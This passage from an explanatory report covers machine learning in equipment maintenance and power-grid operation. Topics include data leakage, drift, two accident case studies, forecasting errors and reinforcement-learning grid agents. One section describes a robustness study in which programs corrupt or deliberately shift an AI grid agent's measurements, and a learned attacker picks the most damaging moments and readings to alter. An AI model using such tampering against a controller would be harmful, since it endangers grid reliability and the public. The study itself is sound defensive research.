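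The drop was much smaller in Ottawa's data, so engineers can't correct for the inflation by lowering every published score by the same amount. Vieira and colleagues found that training on more distinct bearings helped even when the total amount of training data stayed the same. The original Paderborn paper is some evidence against them, because it reported 98.3% accuracy with separate bearings for training and testing, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

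They also examined 18 papers on bearing faults published in 2025. Eight had split their data at random, nine had split it by operating condition, and one did not explain its method. None reported splitting by bearing, and 16 of the 18 gave scores of about 98% or more. The sample was small, but earlier reviews they cite found similar problems in over 90% of papers.

Leakage can also lead a company to buy the wrong model. On Case Western Reserve's data, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 85% on unseen bearings, while the best neural network scored 75%. The same neural network looked perfect in a test with leakage.

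An engineer who sees a nearly perfect score would naturally ask the vendor which machines, by serial number, were in the training data and which were in the test data. The remedy is to put all of a machine's readings in one set or the other. If the company's records identify only sensors, Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor and keeping neighbouring sensors in the same set, because they may pick up vibration from the same bearing.

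The right split between training and test data also depends on how the company will use the tool. Strelzoff and colleagues' test on later data from the same substations suits a model that will stay there, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would perform at a new substation. Even a test on unseen bearings from the same laboratory rig is easier than a test in a working plant, where the mountings, loads and background noise also differ.

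### Faulty sensors

A faulty sensor can make equipment look healthier than it is. Suppose the oil-temperature sensor on the transformer with rising ethylene sticks at 55°C. On a hot afternoon with heavy load, the expected temperature is 70°C, so the feature that compares the two shows the oil 15 degrees cooler than expected, and the model lowers its risk estimate just as the oil gets hottest. If a sensor's readings slowly drift upwards instead, the model overestimates the risk and crews go out to healthy transformers.

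An engineer can often spot a faulty sensor from its raw readings. The value may stay the same for hours while the load changes, or jump when nothing else does. It may also be physically impossible, such as oil colder than the surrounding air in a transformer that has carried a heavy load all day. Checks for these signs are simple enough to run before any reading reaches the model. For expensive equipment, a second sensor or a laboratory oil sample can confirm whether a reading is right.

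Software that fills gaps in the readings should also mark the filled values, so that an engineer can tell a steady transformer from a dead sensor. Replacing a sensor carries a similar but smaller risk. If the new sensor reads two degrees higher than the old one, the model may treat the difference as a change in the transformer.

### Drift

Drift is a change in equipment, sensors or conditions after which a model's past accuracy no longer holds. *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* notes that the six operating conditions in two of the dataset's subsets cause large shifts in sensor readings that are unrelated to wear. Researchers usually correct for this by comparing each reading with what is normal for its operating condition, which is possible because all six conditions occur in the training data. A utility whose grid is changing may encounter a condition that is missing from its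 training data, leaving it without a normal range for comparison.

A model trained on transformers that ran hot in the early evening and cooled overnight can fail when residents buy electric cars and charge them after midnight. A model that scores anomalies will start flagging healthy transformers because their load at 3 a.m. is unlike anything in its records. A model that relies on the daily peak may make a more dangerous error and underestimate the risk, because the peak hasn't changed but the insulation now stays hot all night and ages faster.

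Waiting for missed failures is a slow way to find drift. Suppose recall falls from 80% to 60% in the fleet with 50 failures a year. About four transformers fail in a typical month, and the model will catch two or three of them instead of three or four, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. Over a full year it will catch about 30 instead of 40. That difference is noticeable, but by then the utility has had ten more surprise failures, which would cost $5 million at the earlier example's $500,000 each.

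The model's inputs and alarm count change much sooner. If alarms double in a month without a heatwave or a storm, or if many transformers have loads outside the range in the training data, an engineer should find out why before relying on the scores. Retraining on recent data is the obvious remedy, but it has to wait until enough equipment has failed under the new conditions. Until then, the utility may have to go back to fixed limits and scheduled inspections for the affected transformers.

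### Failures without enough warning

Some failures give no warning in the data. Lightning can destroy a healthy transformer, and a truck can knock down the pole that carries it. If 15 of a fleet's 50 yearly failures are like this, a model can achieve a recall above 70% only by luck, when it raises an alarm on healthy equipment that then happens to fail. An engineer can recognise the problem by reviewing the missed failures and finding normal readings right up to the end. A better algorithm won't help, so the utility needs a sensor that measures something else, spare equipment, or a layout in which losing one unit does little harm.

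Other failures give a warning that comes too late. A warning is useful only if

time from first detectable sign to failure > time between measurements + time needed to respond

The freight train derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023 and the pipeline rupture at Marshall, Michigan, described below, illustrate how predictive maintenance can fail. Neither is known to have been caused by machine learning, but any predictive tool would depend on the same kinds of measurement and response.

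A wheel bearing on one of Norfolk Southern's cars overheated and failed, and 38 cars left the track, some of them carrying hazardous chemicals. The train had passed three hot bearing detectors, trackside devices that measure the heat of passing bearings. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported these readings:

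| Detector | Distance from the previous detector | Bearing temperature above the surrounding air |
|---|---|---|
| Sebring | – | 38°F |
| Salem | about 10 miles | 103°F |
| East Palestine | about 20 miles | 253°F |

Norfolk Southern required crews to stop and inspect a bearing at 170°F above the surrounding air, and treated anything over 200°F as critical. The bearing was well below both limits at Salem, but well above them 20 miles later at East Palestine. A train travelling at 50 miles an hour covers that distance in 24 minutes. The last detector sounded an alarm and the crew began to stop the train, but it derailed before they could.

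The reading at Salem probably understated the danger. According to Fortune's (2024) account of the NTSB hearing, heat from a burning bearing can take a while to reach the outside, where a detector can measure it. After the accident, the six biggest railroads promised to place detectors an average of 15 miles apart and to stop trains at 170°F above the surrounding air. Fortune judged that neither step would have changed the outcome. The figures support that judgment, since the Salem reading was 103°F above the surrounding air and an average spacing of 15 miles still allows gaps of 20 miles.

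A rule based on the rise between detectors might have done better. The bearing gained 65°F between Sebring and Salem, and if it had kept warming at that rate, it would have been above 200°F by East Palestine. This is easy to see in hindsight, but before adopting the rule, a railroad would need to know how many bearings warm by a similar amount and then cool, because the rule would stop those trains too. There were no federal standards for detector placement or alarm limits, and the NTSB asked for more research on detectors.

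### Warnings that nobody acts on

The reading at Salem produced a low-priority alert, which went to a Norfolk Southern office and not to the crew. Federal investigators differ on how much this mattered. The Federal Railroad Administration found that the company's procedures and inadequate staffing for passing on detector data may have contributed to the accident, according to Progressive Railroading, a trade magazine. The NTSB concluded that the train would have derailed even if someone had seen the alert at once. The NTSB's view seems more likely to be right about this train, since the company's rules did not require a stop at 103°F. An office that can miss an alert is still a weakness, because a prompt response could prevent a derailment when a fault develops more slowly.

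An oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan, on 25 July 2010. According to the Associated Press's *NTSB: Neglect, inaction caused Michigan oil spill* (2012), Enbridge had known since 2005 that the pipe was cracked and corroded, but it did not do the excavations that might have prevented the rupture.

Enbridge had plenty of data on its pipeline before it ruptured. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) lists inspections in 2004, 2005, 2007 and 2009 with tools that travel inside the pipe, some designed to measure the wall and one to detect cracks. The inspection contractor mischaracterised the cracks in its analysis of the 2005 data, so Enbridge did not assess them under its separate rules for crack fields, which are clusters of cracks. The NTSB also found that Enbridge had used the wrong wall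 thickness and had not accounted for the tool's measurement error, the growth rate of the cracks, or the interaction between corrosion and cracking.

Errors like these add up, even when each is modest. In an invented example, a tool reports a crack 2 millimetres deep in a wall that the company believes is 7 millimetres thick, which would leave 5 millimetres of sound metal. But the wall is actually 6.4 millimetres thick, the crack is 0.5 millimetres deeper than reported, and it grows by 0.2 millimetres a year. After five years, only 2.9 millimetres of sound metal remain, over 40% less than the engineer was relying on. A model that estimates remaining life from the same inputs would repeat all three errors.

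Enbridge's staff then failed to recognise the rupture for over 17 hours. The workplace-safety magazine ISHN quoted NTSB chairman Deborah Hersman as saying that, through three shifts, they had not followed their own shutdown procedures despite multiple alarms and a loss of pressure. They restarted the line twice, and the restarts accounted for 81% of the 843,444 gallons spilled. If they had kept the line shut, about 160,000 gallons would have escaped. Part of the difficulty was that the low pressure had other possible explanations. The line was in the middle of a planned shutdown when it broke, and a pocket of vapour in the oil can also cause low pressure.

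Companies can often find neglected warnings by counting how many are open, how old they are, and how many staff closed without inspecting the equipment. PG&E's badly installed clamp, which had been in the repair queue since 2021, would have shown up in such a count. Every warning needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it. Warnings about dangerous equipment also need a default precaution, such as running a pipeline at lower pressure until someone has dug down to the suspected crack, so that the public isn't exposed to the full risk if the decision is delayed.

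The company also has to know how far to trust the measurement behind the warning. After the Marshall pipeline rupture, the NTSB asked the Pipeline Research Council International, an industry research body, to review inspection tools' tolerances, how likely the tools are to detect a defect, and how likely they are to identify it correctly. The NTSB also asked for a step-by-step method for assessing pipes that have both corrosion and cracks.

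## How AI is used to forecast and control the power grid

When a transformer fails despite maintenance, control room operators have to keep the rest of the grid working without it. They already use machine learning for some of their forecasts, but tools that recommend what to switch, or switch it themselves, are mostly still in research and trials.

### Keeping supply, demand and lines in balance

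Power lines store almost no electricity, so generation has to match demand from second to second. When demand exceeds generation, generators slow down and the frequency drops below its normal value of 60 hertz in North America or 50 in Europe. Automatic controls correct small gaps within seconds by adjusting some generators. For larger gaps, operators keep reserves of generators, batteries and willing customers that can respond at short notice. If the reserves run out, operators have to disconnect customers to save the rest of the system.

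ERCOT balances the output of about 1,250 generating units against the demand of more than 27 million customers. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Its control centre employs meteorologists and reliability engineers as well as dispatchers, according to *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024).

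Operators must also keep every line within its limits, because an overloaded line heats up and sags towards whatever is below it. Power divides among all the available paths according to their reactance, so operators can't send it down a chosen line. They can only change the generation at each end or switch equipment to change the paths.

Under the N-1 criterion, the grid must be within its limits now and stay within them after losing any single line, transformer or generator. Suppose two equal lines, each rated 100 megawatts, share a 150-megawatt load. Each carries 75 megawatts, so an operator looking only at present flows would see no problem. But if lightning takes out one line, the other has to carry all 150 megawatts, 50% more than its rating. If that line then disconnects too, the load loses power. In a larger grid, the power that line carried would shift to other lines, which might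 also overload.

Under N-1, the pair can deliver only 100 megawatts, half their combined rating. The operator can get the other 50 from a generator close to the load, even if its power costs more. Each line then carries 50 megawatts, and if one fails, the other can carry the full 100. After a failure, the operator has to rearrange the grid again so that it can withstand the next one.

### Forecasting

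A forecasting model has the least authority of any tool in the control room because it only supplies numbers that people and other programs use. Its inputs are usually past demand, weather forecasts, the time and date, and recent measurements, and its output is the expected megawatts for each hour or five-minute interval. Operators need forecasts of load, wind and solar output, and they plan for the net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output.

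ERCOT uses two newer machine-learning tools. One forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other forecasts the power use of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can cut their use quickly. Every hour, both tools produce new forecasts for two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and for a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Each forecast averages the results of seven models, most of which use decision trees. A neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather.

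Averaging forecasts cancels errors that differ between models, but not errors they share. A decision tree predicts an average of outcomes from its training data, so it can't forecast a load higher than any in that data. Averaging many trees doesn't change this. If big new customers connect faster than ERCOT retrains the models, the tree-based forecasts will tend to be too low at the same time.

Grid operators usually check a forecast against other forecasts and hold reserves to cover the remaining error. The reserve they need depends on the largest errors, which a low average error can hide. Suppose an operator has 1,500 megawatts of reserve and tests two load-forecasting models over 1,000 hours. Model A is always wrong by 600 megawatts. Model B is wrong by 300 megawatts in 990 hours but underestimates demand by 4,000 megawatts in the other ten. Model B has the lower average error, 337 megawatts,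 but in those ten hours the reserve would fall 2,500 megawatts short.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 600 MW | 337 MW |
| Root-mean-square error | 600 MW | 499 MW |
| Hours in which the error exhausts the reserve | 0 | 10 |

Model B has the better score on both standard measures, even though the second measure gives extra weight to large errors, but it would leave the operator 2,500 megawatts short in ten of the hours. An engineer comparing the two models should check how often each underestimated demand by more than the reserve, and by how much. There may be little data for this check, because an error that occurs once in 1,000 hours happens about nine times a year, and several of those hours may belong to the same storm.

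Errors in different forecasts can also coincide. If a cold front arrives early, people turn up their heating, and ice on the turbine blades may cut wind output. If the load forecast is 1,000 megawatts too low and the wind forecast is 1,000 too high, the net-load forecast is 2,000 too low.

ERCOT calculates its reserve requirements once a year, which helps the companies that pay for reserves plan their costs. It acknowledges that these requirements could sometimes be too low for reliability. It suggests that machine learning could forecast the need for reserves and warn operators about weather in which net-load forecasts tend to fail. These warnings might be more useful than a small improvement in average error, because operators could buy extra reserves only for the risky days.

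Drift affects these models, as it does models of transformers. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, from March to May 2020, weekday peak demand in PJM's area was 10.4% lower on average. A model's training data would have included no earlier spring like it. Walter and colleagues describe how hard it is to decide when a gradual decline in accuracy calls for retraining or a switch to a backup. They add that alarms and dashboards help only if there are staff to respond. For load forecasts, at least, actual demand is known within hours, so an operator can discover that a model has become inaccurate much sooner than a maintenance department can.

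### Screening possible faults

To apply the N-1 criterion, a computer simulates the loss of each component in turn and looks for overloads. For a hypothetical grid with 5,000 components, one processor would need about eight minutes if each simulation took a tenth of a second. Checking every pair of losses would take nearly 12.5 million simulations, or more than 14 days. Grid companies use many processors, but they still can't check every combination of losses.

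A surrogate model can score possible outages much faster than a full physics calculation. It uses the present flows, voltages and switch positions to rank the outages by how severe their effects would be. The full calculation then checks the highest-ranked ones. If the surrogate overestimates an outage's severity, this check corrects the error but uses some extra computing time. If it ranks a dangerous outage too low, that outage is never checked.

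If 20 of the possible outages would cause an overload and the surrogate sends 99% of such outages to the full calculation, it will miss one outage every five runs on average. If it runs every five minutes, it will miss about 58 a day. These misses won't be spread evenly, because the grid changes slowly and the surrogate may miss the same outage for hours. A cautious operating company would therefore run the full calculation for every single outage and use the surrogate only to select which pairs of outages to check. It would also run the full calculation on a random sample of the outages that the surrogate screened out, to measure how many it misses.

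ERCOT's program for finding the cheapest generation that can still withstand a list of faults is so slow that ERCOT has to limit the studies it runs in real time. Speeding it up with machine learning was only a possibility as of August 2025, but ERCOT thinks this may allow a broader range of studies.

Any such study also depends on an accurate picture of the grid. Operators lost that picture in the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, when alarm software failed. A more routine problem is knowing when new equipment enters service. PJM's staff work this out by reading outage tickets, which is slow and leads to mistakes. PJM tried several algorithms for sorting the tickets, and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, performed best. According to Walter and colleagues, PJM decided against using it. Few tickets involved new equipment, and each company's tickets needed different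 preparation, which could have made the tool less fair or accurate for some companies than for others.

### Recommending an action

A tool that recommends actions has more influence, because an operator under time pressure may consider little besides its recommendation. It uses the state of the grid and a forecast to propose a change in generation or switching. In the two-line example, the right recommendation would be to start the local generator and run it at 50 megawatts.

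Switching is often cheaper, because it needs no extra fuel, but its effects are harder to foresee. Take the earlier pair of lines that carry 400 megawatts between them, with reactances of 0.1 and 0.3. The first carries 300 megawatts. If its rating is 250, it is overloaded. Suppose an operator can reconfigure a substation so that power on the first path has to pass through a further section of line, which raises that path's reactance to 0.2. Its flow falls to

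400 × 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 240 megawatts

The overload is gone, and a simulation of the present state would confirm this. But if the second line failed, the first would have to carry all 400 megawatts. Checking the recommendation therefore requires repeating the N-1 analysis on the rearranged grid, as well as confirming that the overload is gone.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) assumes a workflow in which the AI tool presents its recommendation with the predicted effect and a confidence level. The operator can accept the recommendation, ask for more explanation, or simulate an alternative by hand. This workflow protects the grid only if the operator has time for the last two options.

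PJM has tested a recommendation tool for an unusually difficult case. During a 2022 derecho (a widespread windstorm), PJM ordered the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers without waiting for another fault, because of the risk of cascading outages. PJM's tools and procedures mainly deal with one possible fault and one overloaded component at a time, but that day it had 16 transmission outages, ten possible faults to guard against and several limits at risk of being exceeded.

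Planning for each limit separately can disconnect more people than necessary. If two lines each need 100 megawatts of relief and the same neighbourhoods draw power through both, disconnecting 100 megawatts may be enough, but separate plans could disconnect 200. The proposed method calculates the load to disconnect for all the limits together, then uses a clustering algorithm to offer alternative sets of local lines to switch off. Walter and colleagues report that the tests succeeded, but PJM's staff concluded that an operator would have to verify each plan before sending it to a utility.

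### Closing the loop

Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, following rules that engineers set in advance. A learned controller would use similar measurements to send commands to switches, generators or batteries. Software has to check each command before it is sent, because otherwise a wrong command would take effect before anyone saw it. A wrong command would also change the flows that the controller measures next, so one error can lead to another. A separate program could block any command that fails a power-flow calculation, exceeds a limit on the size of a change, or relies on implausible data, and could return control to conventional automation.

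The main argument for accepting this risk is that some emergencies develop faster than people can respond. The argument is weaker for overloaded lines, because operators often have minutes to respond. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) expected operators to remain in charge of these decisions for the foreseeable future. Several of them worked at RTE, which runs the French transmission grid. They nevertheless let a learned controller run a simulated grid by itself, so their research provides some of the best evidence on what such a controller can do.

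### Learning to run a simulated grid

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, or agent, observes the state of the grid, takes an action and receives a reward, such as a higher score for keeping the grid running cheaply. An action that looks good now may cause trouble later, so the agent has to learn long-run values. In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, it keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it makes the correction

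new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × best Q in the next state − Q(s, a)]

where R is the immediate reward, α is the size of the correction, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent values a switching action at 50. It takes the action, receives a reward of 10, and reaches a state whose best action it values at 60. With γ at 0.9, the action now looks worth 10 + 54, or 64. With α at 0.1, the agent raises its estimate from 50 to 51.4. Over many thousands of simulated steps, news of a later blackout works its way back to the actions that led to it.

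The "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions gave researchers a common simulator for this work. In the 2021 round, which had 100 participants, each agent had to run a grid based on a third of a standard 118-node test network. Every five minutes for up to a week, the agent could change generation, disconnect lines or rearrange substations. It had more than 70,000 separate switching actions to choose from. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose four of these in a row, so no agent could try them all.

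The simulator also contained an opponent that disconnected one of ten lines about once a day for two to eight hours, favouring heavily loaded lines. A line that stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnected automatically. Agents could simulate an action's effect on the present state, but they had no data on future demand, weather or attacks. The run ended as soon as any customer lost power.

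Earlier rounds of the competition had scored agents on how well they ran the grid. In 2021, Marot and colleagues based 30% of the score on whether agents called for help in time. An agent that predicted it would fail could send an alarm and name one of three regions as the source of the trouble. To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent a budget of at most three units, which represented the operator's attention. Each alarm used one unit, and the agent regained 1.5 units a day, so it took 16 hours to regain the unit used by one alarm.

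An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. Any later, and an operator would have no time to study the problem. Any earlier, and the warning would be too vague. The published score for an alarm was

100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| / 25) × region factor

where the region factor was 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. An agent that avoided a blackout got the full 100 points, and one that blacked out without a valid alarm lost 200. The reported scores actually fit a version in which the fraction is squared. By the published formula, for example, an alarm 45 minutes ahead that named the wrong region would earn 40 points, but the results list such alarms at 56.

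The two best agents each got through 16 of 24 test weeks without a blackout. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts (63%) and the runner-up before four of its eight (50%). With so few blackouts, a 95% confidence interval for the winner's rate runs from about 24% to 91%, and one more valid alarm from the runner-up would have made the two rates equal.

Their alarms were worse at locating the trouble. Judging by the scores, the alarms identified the right region for only one of the nine blackouts that had a valid alarm, when guessing would have got about three. The winner also sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, to flag five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable requests for help in situations the agent then survived. The score doesn't separate these from false alarms, because an agent that finished the week got full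 marks however many alarms it had sent.

Both of these agents used actions that the winner of the 2020 competition had learned, but neither relied on reinforcement learning alone. The 2021 winner used a neural network to estimate how actions would affect the lines, searched up to four actions ahead, and tested the best candidates in the simulator. It sent an alarm only when it found no sequence that would relieve an overload. The runner-up used rules and simulation to choose from a prepared list of effective actions. It didn't plan ahead, and it used up its attention budget more often.

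Marot and colleagues then tested how an agent's quality affects the quality of its alarms. They attached the same simple alarm rule to an agent that did nothing and to one that chose its actions using extensive simulation. In this test, the grid blacked out under both agents in all 24 scenarios. The rule gave valid alarms in 14 of them for the passive agent and in 10 for the active one. After they extended the rule to simulate the loss of each line the opponent might attack, the numbers rose to 21 and 13. The active agent dealt with the simple problems itself, so its remaining failures had complicated causes that the rule couldn't detect. A better controller may therefore need a better alarm, and its rare failures may be the hardest for an operator to predict.

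Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough. Newer agents may well do better, but no human operator took part in the 2021 test. The test instead used a budget that recovered at a fixed rate, which is a crude substitute for a person who may already be dealing with another fault.

### Missing and altered data

The competition's agents saw the whole state of the grid, with every measurement correct. In real control rooms, some measurements are missing or wrong. Tjhay and colleagues tested how this affects an existing agent for the same simulator. They ran it on a small 14-node network for up to 28 simulated days and averaged the results over 35 runs. They altered only the agent's observations, not the grid itself.

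In the first test, a program corrupted measurements at random. At each five-minute step, it had a fixed chance of picking another measurement, which it either set to zero or multiplied by a random factor for about half an hour. At the highest chance tested, it picked one at every step, so about six measurements were wrong at any time. At all the lower chances, the agent mostly kept more than 90% of its usual reward and survival time. It took more actions to do so, which would mean more wear and work on a real grid.

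At every step, the second program deliberately shifted values by up to 10% in whatever direction made the agent's best action look least attractive. An earlier study had found that the standard software for checking grid measurements can miss changes of that size. The agent coped well with this too, changing fewer than two actions in every 1,000 steps.

The third program used reinforcement learning to find the most damaging moments and measurements to attack. Under its attacks, the reward earned by the agent controlling the grid and the time it kept the grid running before a blackout both fell below 30% of normal.

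An engineer who had run only the first two tests would have thought the agent was robust. The third result may overstate the danger, because the attacking program could replace values with zero or a very large number, which a simple plausibility check might catch. The program also needed many practice runs against the agent. The results come from a single agent on a tiny network. Tjhay and colleagues did not define how well an agent must perform to count as safe, and they leave that to future work with decision-makers.

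The method can be used more immediately to show which measurements are most likely to change an agent's decisions. For this agent, they were the readings from power lines and from the load at one substation. A utility could install a second sensor at those points, or require the tool to stop giving advice when one of those readings looks wrong.

### When many operators use AI

A grid has many participants, and tools that work well separately may interact badly. RAND, a US research organisation, explored this in a simulation by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. They adapted an existing game with two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, companies that manage the demand of many customers, decide how much to take. The measure of the grid's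 performance is

welfare = benefits of consumption − cost of generation − λ × |supply − demand|

where λ is large, so a mismatch between supply and demand is very costly. The game picks one player at a time, at random, to change its decision. That player chooses among its options with probability

Pr(option) = e^(T × payoff of the option) / sum of e^(T × payoff) over all options

Players therefore usually pick the best option but occasionally pick a bad one. With two options, if T times the difference in payoff is 5, the player picks the worse one about 0.7% of the time.

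Tapia and colleagues gave some players one of four advantages to represent AI. The advantages were seeing every possible level of output or demand rather than only those close to the player's present level, moving more often, having more reliable communications, and choosing the best option more consistently. For each advantage, the researchers varied the number of players who had it from one to about 12 on each side, and ran each case 50 times for 1,000 moves.

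Only the first advantage, the wider choice, caused problems. With three such players on each side, the grid quickly settled near its best performance, at a welfare of about −16,000 in the game's units. With six or more on each side, it improved even faster at first, but a growing number of runs then collapsed towards about −4.5 million, and none that reached that level recovered.

Occasional bad choices were the cause. A player with a narrow range can make only a small mistake, which the next player can correct. But after a huge mistake by a player with the full range, the next player may be unable to make up for it or may make another mistake. When there were enough players with a narrow range, they limited the effect of these mistakes.

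Limiting the AI players to nearby options prevented the collapse. Welfare settled at about −970,000, far better than −4.5 million but well short of the −16,000 that a mixture of players achieved. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a wider limit might work better. They recommend human oversight, or using AI only at points in the grid where a bad decision would do limited harm.

The result is less specific to AI than the working paper's title suggests. In the simulation, a wide range of action combined with random mistakes caused the collapse, and people with the same freedom and error rate would have caused it too. The main result also comes from changing one advantage at a time. A tool that considered every option and also made far fewer mistakes might not cause the collapse, or might cause it only after many more moves.

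The paper also has not had formal peer review, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original game's results. Their model does not include overloaded lines or cascading failures, so it can't show whether AI would make a blackout more likely. The paper still gives engineers a reason to limit how far an automated tool may move a generator's output in one step, and to review that limit as more companies adopt similar tools.

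### What grid operators have put to use

Published lists of possible uses are much longer than lists of tools in service. The table shows what PJM reported in November 2024 and ERCOT in August 2025.

| Tool | Grid operator | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of battery charge and large flexible loads | ERCOT | In use |
| Detection of wrong market prices | ERCOT | In development |
| Faster studies of possible faults | ERCOT | Possible future use |
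| Forecast of power exchanged with neighbouring grids | PJM | Tested, then dropped |
| Detection of unusual local demand | PJM | Tested, then dropped |
| Sorting of outage tickets | PJM | Tested; staff still do the work |
| Planning of emergency disconnections | PJM | Tested, not in use |
| Chatbot for searching manuals and market rules | PJM | Pilot |

Tools were seldom dropped because of poor accuracy. PJM's forecast of exchanges with its neighbours did very well at some connections, and there was a plan to put it into service. But volunteers with other jobs had built it, and nobody was available to maintain it. The tool for detecting unusual demand showed a storm moving across the region but gave operators no guidance on how to respond. Walter and colleagues advise companies to ask before they start whether anyone will be able to act on the result.

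ERCOT describes other obstacles. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to reach. It has traditionally hired people for their knowledge of power systems, and few of its staff are ready to build machine-learning tools. Security rules for critical equipment also limit its use of cloud computing. ERCOT says the difficulty of explaining the models' results has also slowed adoption. It hopes methods that show how much each input contributed to a result will help. Such a method might show that a forecast is high mainly because of the temperature. An operator could then notice a faulty temperature reading, but if the reading was accurate, the operator would still not know whether the model had responded to it correctly.

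ERCOT also suggests that language models could help operators in emergencies by interpreting grid data and recommending actions such as disconnecting customers, but it warns in the same report that these models lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to physical principles. The suggestion is hard to reconcile with CISA's advice to keep language models out of safety decisions. PJM's chatbot is a more modest use, since employees can check its answers against the manual.

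Other grid operators were at a similar stage in 2024. *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* (2024), from ISON, a network of system operators, described AI decision support as the subject of "significant research scoping work". CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, ran a working group on machine learning in grid operation from 2022 to mid-2024, partly because operators face too much data and a growing mental load.

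In November 2024, NERC, which sets mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. The paper drew on a survey, discussed human factors, and left final decisions to the operator. It is not binding, so a utility that wanted to let AI act without an operator's approval would have to look to the existing standards for limits.

NERC has since taken stronger action on a different AI problem, how data centres draw power from the grid. The *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that enforces NERC's standards, reports a Level 3 alert on large computing loads. The alert sets out seven actions for grid companies, which had until 3 August 2026 to respond. NERC had seen such loads drop or oscillate within seconds, leaving little or no time to react. A forecast in five-minute steps, like ERCOT's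 for large flexible loads, can't show changes that fast, so protection has to come from the connection's design and automatic controls.

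## AI in engineering design and analysis

A grid company has to study a data centre's connection before agreeing to it, so engineers' work begins years before the centre draws any power. Surrogate models could make these studies much faster. Researchers are also testing whether language models can read a description of a beam or frame and do the calculations.

### What a grid connection study checks

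Engineers use a connection study to check whether the grid would stay within its limits after a new customer or generator connects. They add the project to a computer model of the future grid and calculate flows and voltages at times of high and low demand. They repeat this for each outage that the N-1 criterion covers. They also check that circuit breakers could interrupt the largest short-circuit current and that generators would stay in step after a fault. Requirements vary between companies. *Comparative Analysis of Large Load Interconnection Requirements Across U.S. Transmission Entities* (2026) draws on separate documents from Dominion, Duke and Southern, and on ERCOT's rules for how large computing loads must ride through disturbances.

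Suppose two lines, each rated 300 megawatts, supply a town that uses 200, and a data centre asks for 500. Under N-1, the grid must still meet demand after losing any one line, so the pair can deliver only 300 megawatts and the data centre can have 100. To supply all 500, the grid would need 700 megawatts of capacity after such a loss. ERCOT's Jeff Billo gave a similar example in KSAT's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas’ grid* (2026), in which a developer who wants 500 megawatts in 2028 gets 100 until ERCOT completes an upgrade in 2030.

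ERCOT designed its process for a queue of 40 to 50 projects, but in 2025 it received 225 new requests. It studied them one at a time, so other projects had often joined the queue by the time a study was finished, and engineers had to start again. KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads* (2026) reports that Billo called this a "study doom loop". ERCOT is switching to studying projects in batches.

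By September 2026, data centres and similar customers had asked ERCOT for more than 420 gigawatts, against a peak demand of about 91 gigawatts, according to *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* (2026). The paper warns against treating these requests as a forecast, since developers won't build all the projects. This uncertainty adds to the calculations, because ten projects that each may or may not go ahead create 1,024 possible versions of the grid to study.

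### How a surrogate model answers

To build a surrogate, an engineer chooses a range of cases that differ in, for example, demand, generation and equipment outages, and solves each one with a physics program. The engineer then trains a neural network or other model to predict the solutions from the inputs, and tests it on solved cases that were not in its training data. The model can then estimate the answer to a new case almost immediately.

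Engineering students in Uruguay have trained a model that estimates the state of the national power grid about 40 times faster than existing software, according to El Observador's *Estudiante de Ingeniería descubre cómo predecir el estado de la red eléctrica*. The model takes the grid's layout and the demand and generation at every node and produces an estimate in one pass, whereas existing programs approach the solution through repeated corrections. Those programs already need only milliseconds per case, so the gain matters mainly in studies with millions of cases, which can take weeks.

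The range of training cases needs particular care when data centres are involved. They can add a large load where there was almost none, and a surrogate trained only on past demand would have no examples of this. *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* therefore adds 149 hypothetical data-centre loads, in ten metropolitan clusters, to Texas2k, a synthetic network that resembles ERCOT's. The loads' limits range from 300 megawatts at the lowest connection voltage to 2,000 at the highest.

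Published speed-ups also depend on which steps the researchers count. *A Machine Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power-Communication Networks* (2026) replaced a slower model of how failures affect a 118-node grid and its communication network with a machine learning surrogate. For 10,446 combinations of failures, the slower model took 228.5 seconds and the surrogate took 1.44 seconds, making it 158 times faster. Preparing the inputs took nearly all of the 1.44 seconds. The prediction step alone was about 18,000 times faster than the slower model, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure.

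Even the figure of 158 leaves out the time spent on training and on the slow calculations that supplied the training data. A surrogate therefore saves time only if engineers use it on many more cases than they needed to train it. The same grid could lose three components in about 14.7 million ways. The slower model would need 89 hours to analyze them all, while the surrogate would need about 35 minutes at its measured speed, provided it stayed accurate for triple failures.

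### The speed-ups claimed in 2026

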